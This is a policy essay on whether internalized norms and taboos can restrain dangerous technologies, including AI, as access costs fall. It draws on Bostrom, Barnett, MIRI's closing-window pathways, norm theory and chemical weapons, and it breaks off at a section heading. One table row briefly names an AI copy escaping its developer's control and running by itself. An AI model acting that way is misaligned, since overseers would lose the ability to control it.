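# Taboos and internalized norms as restraints on technologies that become cheap

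## Why restrictions weaken when a technology becomes cheap

Governments keep many dangerous technologies in check by making them hard to obtain. A nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Chemical weapons are much cheaper, yet most states do not use them. One explanation is that states and people follow a norm, a shared rule that they keep partly because they expect others to keep it and to disapprove of breaches. A norm is internalized when people keep it even if nobody would detect or punish a breach, because breaking it feels wrong to them. A taboo is stronger still, in that people mostly do not consider the forbidden act an option at all. Whether norms and taboos can restrain a technology matters most when getting the same capability takes less and less money, material, skill and time.

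Suppose only ten organizations in the world can build some dangerous device, and governments ban it. Inspectors can visit all ten. If the device then becomes cheap enough for ten thousand people to build in rented workshops, the ban is still law, but it is no longer obvious what would make anyone obey it.

### What a fall in cost does to each kind of restraint

Governments can restrict a technology by withholding something its builders need. This has worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts nine states that possess them and no non-state actor believed ever to have had one, and he gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit. But a technology often becomes cheap because builders have found a way around the scarce ingredient, which leaves governments with nothing to withhold. According to an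 article in Just Security, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks export controls on AI chips only delay the spread of AI, because technology eventually gets past any chokepoint.

Governments can also look for violators and punish them, though punishment deters only people who mind it. To find violators, governments have to watch everyone who could commit the act, nearly all of whom have no intention of doing so, so the effort grows with the number of capable people. Cheap projects also tend to be small, with fewer purchases, buildings and staff for an investigator to notice.

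Some people refuse to use a technology out of conviction. A chemist who thinks it monstrous to make nerve gas thinks so whether the ingredients cost a million dollars or a hundred, so a lower cost does not directly weaken the conviction. But it does increase the number of people whose conviction has to hold. Let the violation rate $p$ be the probability that one capable actor breaks the norm in a given year. If $n$ actors decide independently, the chance of at least one breach in that year is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, this chance is about 1 per cent with ten actors and over 99.99 per cent with ten thousand. To bring it back to 1 per cent with ten thousand actors, the violation rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

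It is crude to assume that actors decide independently, since people copy one another and a single spectacular breach can give many others the idea. Bostrom and his co-authors describe a further problem, the unilateralist's curse, which arises even when everyone means well. When many actors judge the same act on different evidence, the one who most underestimates the danger is the one who goes ahead. A large project also employs hundreds of people who can object, resign or inform the authorities, but once a technology becomes cheap, one person may be able to use it without anyone's agreement.

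### The argument, premise by premise

People who expect restraint to fail for this reason argue roughly as follows.

1. The access cost of a dangerous technology falls over time.
2. As it falls, more actors become able to build or use the technology, and their motives become more varied.
3. Control of supply stops working, because builders no longer depend on anything scarce.
4. Detection must then reach everyone who might be capable, which in the end means the general population.
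5. Norms alone do not suffice, because among so many people someone will break them.
6. So restraint ends either in pervasive surveillance, meaning monitoring of the population close enough to catch almost any attempt, or in failure.

This report tests the fifth premise, but the others also have weaknesses. Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 if a breach still requires access to a limited set of sites, materials or professions, because inspectors can then monitor only those (targeted verification). The argument also depends on an unstated assumption about how much damage a breach does. A society can survive one person in a million breaking a norm if each breach is a local crime, but not if a single breach kills a billion people.

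### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In the best-known statement of the argument, Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom supposes that a bomb then required only glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, some of the expelled students guess the reason. If it confiscates glass, shards remain all over the landscape. In the optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, states resort to on-the-spot executions, paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb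 from the ruins.

Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes" and draws from it the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present world order. States cannot reliably prevent illegal acts by individuals, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and a large population has the usual range of human motives, including a few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and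 supposes that they act from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or the wish to see what happens.

How easy a weapon can safely become to make depends on how much harm it can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If they could release a germ that kills billions with the same amount of work, he expects civilization would end within a few years.

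Under "preference modification", he explains why he doubts the alternative to premise 5, that people will refuse. If one willing person is enough to cause a catastrophe, shrinking the residual doesn't help unless it shrinks to zero. Even if a catastrophe takes several hundred willing people, he thinks the bar is still very low. He estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because he assumes nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the number of destroyers a future technology would require. Halving the residual moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range if the possible thresholds are spread evenly over three to six powers of ten.

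Bostrom gives little support for a claim that much of his argument depends on. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, but he doesn't measure it. He also takes the distribution of motives as given, so that dangerous people must be removed from it one by one, and doesn't examine how shared disapproval forms or spreads. He does accept some exceptions. While a technology still takes specialist skill, screening the staff of a few laboratories could make what he calls a meaningful dent in the risk, and his partial remedies include keeping up the global taboo on biological weapons. He puts races between states in a separate category, in which ordinary incentives push a few powerful actors toward destruction, and his notes place a race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work) in that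 category. There, he writes, a change in the preferences of even a few states could help a great deal. His case against relying on conviction is therefore strongest for cheap weapons in the hands of people who want mass death. Someone who builds a dangerous AI system, by contrast, may want only money or credit and may sincerely believe the system is safe.

Bostrom sees preventive policing as the only general remedy when weapons become cheap. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. The system would have to be built in advance, and perhaps kept on standby, because a vulnerability might appear with only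 days of warning. Bostrom grants that such a system could entrench a despot, and he leaves open whether it would be desirable on balance. He also does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The claim that an AI pause would need a police state

Matthew Barnett applied the same reasoning to AI in his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He thought it fairly likely (10 to 50 per cent) that society would restrict advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end date, and he thought this would probably be a mistake.

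Barnett argues that human-level intelligence can be had cheaply, since the human brain runs on 12 watts. Using Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computation, he estimates that training a human-level system should eventually be possible with about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000 per cent, about a decade of further progress would undo the increase. Better algorithms also lower the cost of training. He argues that they come mostly from small experiments and openly shared papers, so stopping them would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Any country that defied the ban might become enormously rich, and governments have failed to suppress even tax havens, which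 offer far smaller gains. Barnett concludes that "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades is a global police state, though he admits that this is uncertain and does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting one.

The brain comparison shows what is physically possible, but not in which decade it will happen. The point about small experiments is also open to challenge. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that historically the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate. If so, a limit on big computing clusters would also slow the fall in cost that is supposed to defeat the limit. The essay's discussion of norms is even less developed. Barnett cites the moratoriums on human cloning and on editing the human germline as pauses that became lasting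 bans, and he imagines the public coming to fear AI in the same way. But when he asks what would sustain an AI pause, he considers only incentives and enforcement. Jeffrey Heninger took up this omission in a reply.

Opponents of a pause fear the remedy, and so do some people who want the world to be able to restrain AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favors building that ability, but one of its central concerns is that many versions of international restraint tend to concentrate power.

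### How fast AI capabilities become cheap

Premise 1 can be measured, at least roughly. Researchers pick a level of capability, usually a score on standard tests, and estimate how much training compute (the arithmetic spent on creating a model) developers needed to reach it in successive years. Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article published by Epoch AI in February 2026 that represents his own view. His best guess is that the compute required falls about tenfold a year, and he puts 80 per cent probability on a figure between twofold and fiftyfold. If chip prices stay constant, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 after three years at the tenfold rate. The same fall would take ten years at the twofold rate and less than two at the fiftyfold rate.

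Other estimates are both lower and higher than his. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply a fall of only three- to fourfold a year. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley institute that favors restraint, reported a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, the team fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the team estimated about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

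One critic, in the discussion under the full post, replied that the method was clearly unreliable, since its results for single capability levels ranged from about twofold a year to almost 30,000-fold. Later models may also score well because developers tuned them to the tests, and reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. The critic still thought threefold was too low for this kind of catching up, and made a forecast for one capability level that implied a drop of about 13-fold in a year. Ho is just as blunt about his own field, noting that companies rarely publish their training compute, that the fitted lines rest on a handful of points, and that a colleague's objection to one of his papers suggested the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Even so, the evidence points to a fall of several times a year. In September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye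 of Epoch AI similarly reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold year over year.

The cost of the most advanced systems, which these figures do not cover, has been going up. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, AI companies are building single data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars, while Chinese developers of openly downloadable models have come close to American systems only months old. Only a few organizations can afford to be first to a new capability, but many more can afford it a few years later.

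The second group partly depends on the first. Ho thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data, including data generated by larger models, and from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation cannot provide a capability that no larger model has yet. To the extent that cheap systems depend on expensive ones in this way, restraint among the few who can afford the expensive systems also delays the cheap ones, and premise 2 does not apply until somebody has built the first expensive system.

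### What would close the window for governments

The most detailed account of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI also comes from MIRI. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026; not the Matthew Barnett of the police-state essay) asks what would prevent governments from restraining AI later if they decided to. His benchmark is a treaty under which states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and verify one another's compliance. This large-scale targeted verification can work at present because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

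Barnett identifies fifteen pathways by which the option could disappear and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Examples | How far states could reverse them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance fails | Chips spread through smuggling or ordinary sales; chip production disperses | Mostly difficult |
| The compute threshold loses its effect | More efficient algorithms; training spread over many small clusters | Difficult to almost impossible |
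| Someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model | A developer trains it, releases it, or loses control of a copy that can run by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics turns against restraint | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, states that refuse inspection | Reversible to difficult |

Falling cost weakens the second group. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As it falls, governments have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters. In the limit, which is premise 4 applied to AI, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks that control through computing hardware would probably become infeasible by then.

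The third group could bring the same result much sooner. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models occupy about one terabyte, ordinary training already leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A leak or a public release can therefore sharply cut the cost of access to such a model overnight, without any progress in algorithms. Barnett concludes that a workable regime has to prevent the training of such models, including models that are not dangerous themselves but could automate the research that leads to dangerous ones.

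Barnett gives no dates or probabilities for any of this, and he argues that nobody can, because no one knows how many untracked chips are too many or how to predict what a system will be able to do once trained. Governments might discover the point of no return only after passing it. He therefore recommends that states take modest steps early: tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China. He expects these steps to impose a relatively small burden today.

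Barnett's plan relies almost not at all on conviction. He discusses public support for restraint and observes that the leaders of AI companies are selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI, but none of his fifteen pathways concerns whether researchers would refuse the work. He does note that relatively few people can push the frontier forward, so a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret program unnoticed. For the same reason, a refusal among those few could matter a lot as long as AI development still needs them. Barnett warns that once AI systems can do the research, restrictions aimed at human researchers lose most of their effect. A norm held only by those researchers would weaken in the same way.

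## What an internalized norm is and how it changes a decision

People leave weapons unused for many reasons, and only some still apply when a weapon becomes cheap and easy to hide. A general may fear retaliation, a chemist may find the work disgusting, and a head of state may see no advantage in using the weapon. Telling these cases apart requires a more exact definition of a norm than "a shared rule".

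### Norms, internalized norms and taboos

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people know, expect and prefer. By her definition, "do not make nerve gas" is a social norm among the world's chemists if enough of them know the rule and prefer to follow it under two conditions. The first is that each expects enough of the others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and the second is that each believes enough of the others think he ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some chemists will also need to believe that the others might punish them for breaking it.

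Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist without anyone following it. If the chemists came to believe that most of their colleagues were secretly selling nerve gas, many might start selling it too, even though they would have preferred that nobody did.

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book, Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how an internalized norm changes a decision. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about points cheats whatever he expects the other to do. Suppose instead that he feels guilt worth 2 points when he cheats a cooperator, but none when the other player also cheats. If he thinks the other will cooperate with probability $r$, he expects $3r$ from cooperating and $2r +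 (1-r)$, or $1+r$, from cheating, so he cooperates only if $r$ is above one half. If he felt the same guilt whatever the other player did, he would expect only $3r-1$ from cheating and would always cooperate.

Bicchieri calls an unconditional commitment of this sort a moral norm. She writes that she would feel repugnance at killing someone she deeply disliked, even in a world without laws. She concedes in a footnote that such commitments can break, citing the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers.

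An internalized norm can be conditional or unconditional. A chemist may refuse to make nerve gas, even alone in a locked laboratory, because he thinks his colleagues are right to expect this of him, and still change his mind if they give in. *How we learn social norms* counts a norm as internalized only if people keep it even when those around them break it. It also suggests that people may store the norm as one of their own values, as a belief about what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. In a crisis, someone who holds the norm as a value may keep it alone, someone who follows the majority will change when the majority does, and someone with only a default may drop it as soon as a tempting alternative appears.

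In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) describes a taboo as a particularly forceful prohibition on something that people consider dangerous. Her case is the nuclear taboo, which forbids the first use of nuclear weapons but not developing them, owning them or preparing to use them. She stresses that the taboo has a bright line, because any use would put the world in a new and unpredictable situation. She also argues that people now take it for granted, so that uses some American officials once found plausible are practically unthinkable. Tannenwald locates the taboo in the international community as a whole, and adds that countries may have internalized it to different degrees. A leader can therefore know that a taboo exists, and expect outrage if he breaks it, without having internalized it himself.

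### Restraint that depends on being seen

One question helps to separate conviction from other motives: would the actor still abstain if the act were secret, safe and profitable?

A state held back by fear of retaliation would act if nobody could trace the attack. A commander who avoids gas because the wind might blow it back over his own troops is being prudent, and he would use a gas that could not harm them. Habits also change with circumstances. Bicchieri's example of a collective habit is that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter. They do so for their own reasons, regardless of what others expect, and take the coats off when the weather turns warm.

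Concern for reputation is harder to classify. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the word "tradition" to "taboo". He argues that leaders have held back partly because using the bomb would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. A leader restrained only by these concerns would use the bomb if he could do so secretly. But a state can hardly destroy a city with a nuclear weapon and keep it secret, so reputation may restrain him about as well as conscience would. It would restrain him much less from using a germ that one person could release anonymously.

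Nobody can run the secrecy test on a real government, and the fact that a government abstains does not show why. Realist scholars, who explain what states do by power and interest, suspect that the nuclear taboo is just prudence. Tannenwald answers with evidence from opinion polls, diplomatic statements, the private moral worries of decision-makers, and changes in military policy. She also points out that the United States government long resisted the taboo, which counts against the view that powerful states created it for their own convenience. Still, this evidence is better at showing that a norm exists than how many leaders would keep it if no one were watching.

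Outward conformity can also mislead the people who conform. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because they believe others expect it. They take the other women's veils as proof of religious conviction, so each thinks she is the only dissenter. People may also keep believing in a norm about private behavior because they cannot see how often others break it. Bicchieri suspects that such norms outlast others for this reason, but that they can decay very quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. A norm against secret weapons work could decay in the same way, because the discovery of one large hidden program would show everyone that they had been wrong to expect others to comply.

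Bicchieri lists three motives for following a norm: fear of punishment, the wish to please, and the belief that other people's expectations are reasonable. The first two lose most of their force when people are anonymous. She argues that a norm can survive anonymity only if a critical number of people find the expectations reasonable.

### A rule for one actor's decision

A simple rule shows how these motives combine. An actor abstains when

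$$B < K + pS + M$$

Here $B$ is the benefit he expects from the act, $K$ is the access cost, $p$ is the probability that someone detects him, and $S$ is the sanction he then suffers, including prison, retaliation and disgrace. $M$ is the internalized cost, which he bears even if nobody finds out. $M$ need not be an emotion. Bicchieri thinks that people conform because they accept others' expectations as legitimate, and that guilt only follows from this. The rule only requires $M$ to measure how much extra benefit it would take to make him act.

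Economists have used similar rules for decades. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) traces them to a model by George Akerlof, in which a person who breaks a norm gains materially but suffers if he believes in the norm, and loses reputation in proportion to the number of other people who believe in it. In that model, people may follow a norm that they don't believe in and that makes them poorer. The rule above separates the two losses by placing the loss of reputation, which depends on detection, in $S$.

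Suppose the benefit is 100 and the expected sanction 10, in whatever units one likes, while the access cost falls from 200 to 2.

| Benefit $B$ | Access cost $K$ | Expected sanction $pS$ | Internalized cost $M$ | $K + pS + M$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 210 | Abstains |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 | Acts |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 150 | 162 | Abstains |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 150 | 162 | Acts |

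Without a norm, the actor abstains only while the technology is expensive. Once it is cheap, a government relying on punishment alone would have to raise the expected sanction from 10 to more than 98 to stop him. If the sanction for an offender who is caught is 100, the government now catches one offender in ten and would have to catch nearly all of them. This is a simplified version of the argument for pervasive surveillance. The government could instead make the sanction ten times harsher, but that would not deter people who expect to die in the attempt.

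With an internalized cost of 150, the actor would abstain even if the technology were free. No fall in access cost can make him act as long as $M$ is greater than $B - pS$. But if the benefit doubles to 200, he acts. A norm can therefore hold when a technology becomes cheap and still fail when the benefit of using it rises, for instance because a war is going badly or a rival is about to get the technology. Both changes may happen together, since the engineering that makes a device cheaper often makes it more useful.

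The discomfort people feel at breaking an internalized norm can change too, because people adjust their consciences to what they do. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which people can reduce this discomfort by persuading themselves that their behavior is acceptable. Making people more averse to immorality can then backfire, because they have more to gain from such excuses and pick them up from one another. But Rabin finds that stronger aversion does reduce the behavior if people are influenced mainly by what others do and not by what others say.

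A model by Calabuig and colleagues, in the same review, poses a bigger problem for the idea that conviction doesn't depend on price. People in it choose how much effort to put into a common project, then shift their personal norms toward what they and their groupmates did. In the long run, the average personal norm settles at the average effort that would maximize people's own material payoffs. If dangerous technologies worked the same way, a fall in access cost would eventually reduce $M$ as well as $K$. They may not always work this way, because effort in the model is a matter of degree, so people can depart slightly from what they think is right and then adjust their norms. Someone who abstains under a bright-line norm has made no small departure to adjust to.

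### When people refuse to weigh the act

The rule assumes that an actor weighs gains against losses, which people refuse to do under a taboo. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, studies this refusal. It defines a "sacred value" as one that a community treats as beyond comparison with ordinary goods, and a "taboo trade-off" as an exchange of such a value for money or convenience.

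In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time, even when he went on to save the boy. Other participants read that he had enough resources to save only one of two dying boys. Here long deliberation improved their opinion of him. Tetlock calls this conflict between two sacred values a "tragic trade-off", and people accept that it requires hard thought.

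An actor who holds a taboo therefore differs somewhat from one with a very large $M$. He does not weigh the act's benefit against its costs unless he first comes to regard the act as an option, and a larger offer may offend him instead of tempting him. But he can come to regard it as an option if someone presents it as a way to protect another sacred value. A leader who would never gas enemy soldiers to save money may consider it to save his own soldiers' lives, as General George Marshall did in 1945.

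Bicchieri's account of decision-making gives a further reason to doubt that taboos stop national leaders from deliberating. She argues that people mostly follow norms automatically, when something in the situation reminds them of a stored rule. They are more likely to deliberate when they have time, when others will hold them accountable, and when the consequences are important and long-lasting. A leader considering a terrible weapon often meets at least the last two conditions. Tetlock's participants, by contrast, were judging a stranger in a short story and could be indignant without giving anything up. The experiment is good evidence that people punish open calculation about sacred values. Such punishment may keep a proposal from reaching a leader, since an adviser who raises it risks his standing, but the experiment does not show what the leader will do if the proposal arrives.

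### How people come to internalize a norm

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argue in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that international norms typically pass through three stages. First, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a critical mass of states. Then comes a cascade, in which other states adopt the norm largely because they want to look legitimate and belong. Finally, people internalize the norm and stop arguing about it. Many norms never reach the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that it rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and they add that it matters which states these are, because some are indispensable to the norm's purpose.

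Finnemore and Sikkink write mainly about states, whereas cheap technology puts the decision in the hands of individuals. The last stage of their account is the most relevant to these people. It gives a large role to professional training, which teaches doctors or soldiers what to value as well as how to do the job. Someone who learns the skill outside the profession does not get that training.

Norms against new technologies also start at a disadvantage. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups* describes internalization as a process that begins in early childhood and leaves people with norms that are extremely hard to change, but nobody grew up with a prohibition on a device that did not yet exist. Campaigners can get around this by linking the device to something people already abhor. In Tannenwald's account, the core of the nuclear taboo is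 the much older intuition that it is wrong to kill the innocent and to cause excessive destruction.

People also learn norms from being punished by their neighbors. The political scientist Robert Axelrod examined why the neighbors bother in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), using simulated groups of twenty players. When a player cheated, he gained 3 points and each other player lost 1. Any player who saw him could punish him, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. Since punishers lost points that others kept, players tended to stop punishing, and cheating came back. Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players could also punish anyone who saw a cheat and let him go. Players who looked away now risked losing points too, and in his simulations the norm held.

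But the result is fragile. When Galán and Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005, they found they could get the opposite outcome by running it longer or slightly changing its settings. Axelrod's players also never internalize anything. They punish because that strategy has scored well, and they cheat when the chance of being seen is low enough.

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, gave simulated people the ability to care about a norm for its own sake. Each person decides whether to join a collective effort and whether to punish those who do not. The effort is either a struggle against nature, such as defense against predators, or a contest with another group. People choose whatever gives them the highest utility, which at the start includes only material payoffs, but the weight a person gives the norm can evolve.

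In both settings the simulated populations evolved to internalize norms under a wide range of conditions. They did so much more readily when groups promoted punishing free riders, while promoting participation alone was not effective. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, similarly report that norms which put punishment ahead of cooperation prompt internalization. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, draw on Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, for the point that punishing can become less of a burden, since a group with few offenders has few to punish. If these models are right, enforcement helps produce conviction, and people come to obey a norm unobserved partly because others punished the breaches they did observe.

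Most individuals in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations ended up moderately attached to the norm. In some cases there was also a small minority of "undersocialized" people, who were completely immune to norms, and another of "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for their group at any material cost. Gavrilets's institute, NIMBioS, offered psychopaths as an example of the undersocialized and suicide bombers as a possible example of the oversocialized. Strong internalization is not protective in itself, since a suicide bomber may be devotedly following a norm of his own group that is wrong.

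Odouard and colleagues object that this model made punishment too easy, since groups could punish every free rider, and that it took the social pressure to conform as given. In their own simulations, about half of all actions go unobserved, and individuals know how likely they are to be seen. The group withholds its shared benefits only from those it catches. Some individuals are internalizers, who do what most of their group does even when it leaves them worse off, so they will internalize cheating if most of the group cheats.

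Internalizers never took over the population. On average they made up between almost none and about a third of it, and they did not necessarily cooperate more than anyone else. Yet they substantially raised cooperation among the others, most of all when they were only about 10 per cent of the population. They also helped cooperation recover after it had nearly vanished and made periods of high cooperation last longer. Contrary to expectation, cooperative groups did not generally contain more internalizers. Two differently built models gave much the same results, which answers some of the worry that the findings depend on how a simulation is built.

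These models all address how the capacity for internalizing norms might have evolved, and they measure average cooperation, so a group with a few cheats can still do very well in them. Preventing every use of a weapon takes far more than high average cooperation. The effort needed to reach the last few people also matters. *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021) treats internalization as an investment that a group makes through parents, schools and peers. It turns some members into "acolytes", who behave well without incentives, and leaves others as "opportunists". A group that weighs the resources needed for teaching against those needed for punishment may well stop before it has converted everybody.

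### From one actor to thousands

If ten thousand people decide independently and each has a one in a thousand chance of violating the norm in a given year, the earlier formula for many actors makes at least one breach that year nearly certain. The yearly chance stays near 1 per cent only if the violation rate is about one in a million, and even then the risk accumulates over the years.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that actors break the norm independently. The norm might instead hold completely in 99 years out of 100 and collapse in the remaining year, when each actor breaks it with probability one in ten. The average violation rate would still be one in a thousand, and ten thousand actors would still commit an average of ten breaches a year. But the chance of any breach in a given year would be 1 per cent instead of near certainty, and the year of collapse would see about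 a thousand breaches.

Since people follow norms partly because others do, some clustering of this kind is likely. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled it by giving each person a threshold, the share of others who must act before he does. In his best-known example, one person in a crowd of a hundred will riot whatever happens, another will riot if he sees one rioter, another if he sees two, and so on, so all hundred riot. If the person who needs to see one rioter needed to see two instead, only the first person would riot. Gavrilets and colleagues show that larger populations can change just as abruptly. When people's thresholds are similar and moderate, either almost everyone acts or almost nobody does, and a small shift in the average threshold can move the population from one state to the other.

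So the formula may overstate the danger from people who share a norm, because they mostly comply together, and understate how badly things go when they don't. It fits people who are immune to the norm better, because they ignore whether others comply. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a thousand is immune and everyone else always obeys the norm. Out of ten thousand capable people, only ten might then violate it. To keep the yearly chance of a breach below 1 per cent, cost and fear of punishment need only hold each of those ten to a violation rate of one in a thousand, rather than one in a million. Detection remains a problem, because inspectors who cannot tell which ten are immune still have to watch all ten thousand. This reduction in risk is greatest where a profession can screen the people it admits.

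### Well-meaning actors and the unilateralist's curse

Some people who break a norm mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider several well-meaning actors who each estimate, with some error, the value of a step such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each actor takes the step if their estimate is positive, so the most optimistic one goes ahead, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

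Suppose a step is harmful by one unit, and actors' errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A single actor who goes ahead if the step looks beneficial will do so with a probability of about 16 per cent. With ten such actors, each judging separately, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 82 per cent, even though each is as careful and decent as the single actor.

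An internalized norm reduces this risk by raising the estimated value an actor requires before taking the step. If each actor felt bound not to act unless that estimate exceeded two units, the probability with ten actors would fall from 82 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. With ten thousand actors, the threshold would have to rise to about 3.75 units to bring the probability down to 1 per cent. A thousand times as many actors would therefore need a norm less than twice as strong, because a bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. This is more encouraging than the figure of one in a million suggests, but only if errors follow such a curve and everybody feels the norm. Even a single person with a fixed delusion or no scruples would violate these assumptions.

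A norm's effect also depends on what it forbids. "Do no harm" has no effect on an actor who sincerely believes he is doing good, but a norm against the act itself, or against acting alone, would still make him hesitate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend something close to a norm against acting alone. They say actors in this position should share their evidence where they can, and otherwise give weight to what the rest of the group would decide instead of relying on their own judgment. The drawback is that the group will sometimes miss out on a beneficial step.

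### Harms that one breach completes

How low the violation rate has to be depends on how much harm a single violation does. Suppose ten thousand people, acting independently, each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the norm in a given year, so about ten do in a typical year. If each violation is a gas attack on a single building, halving the rate saves half the victims. If a single violation releases a germ that spreads around the world, halving the rate barely helps, because the yearly chance of disaster falls only from over 99.99 per cent to about 99.3 per cent.

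Other harms occur only when breaches accumulate beyond the number society can absorb. If it takes twenty breaches in one year to cause a collapse, the actors in this example have about one chance in three hundred of causing it. Halving the violation rate lowers that chance to about one in three million. A norm that is far from perfect can therefore greatly reduce the risk of a harm that takes many breaches, provided that the breaches do not trigger one another.

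## Why most states do not use chemical weapons although they are cheap

Chemical weapons resemble the cheap technologies that worry Bostrom and Matthew Barnett. Many states could acquire them at little cost, but very few have.

### What it takes to acquire them

Chlorine, the first lethal gas used on a large scale in war, is an industrial chemical that factories and waterworks buy by the tonne. Nerve agents require more skill and equipment, yet Iraq and Syria both made them. When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Armed groups have also obtained chemical agents. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the Islamic State used sulphur mustard in Syria.

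Only eight of the 193 members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention have declared a stockpile. Far more have a chemical industry that could produce one, so expense cannot be holding most of them back.

Gas is cheap to obtain, but it is not always a cost-effective way to kill, because soldiers can wear masks and protective suits. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that gas was the easiest to defend against of all the new offensive weapons of the early twentieth century. Artillery may kill enemy soldiers more effectively. The benefit of breaking the norm against chemical weapons is therefore often small, and a norm would have more difficulty restraining a technology that was both cheap and overwhelmingly effective.

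### A ban that came before the weapon

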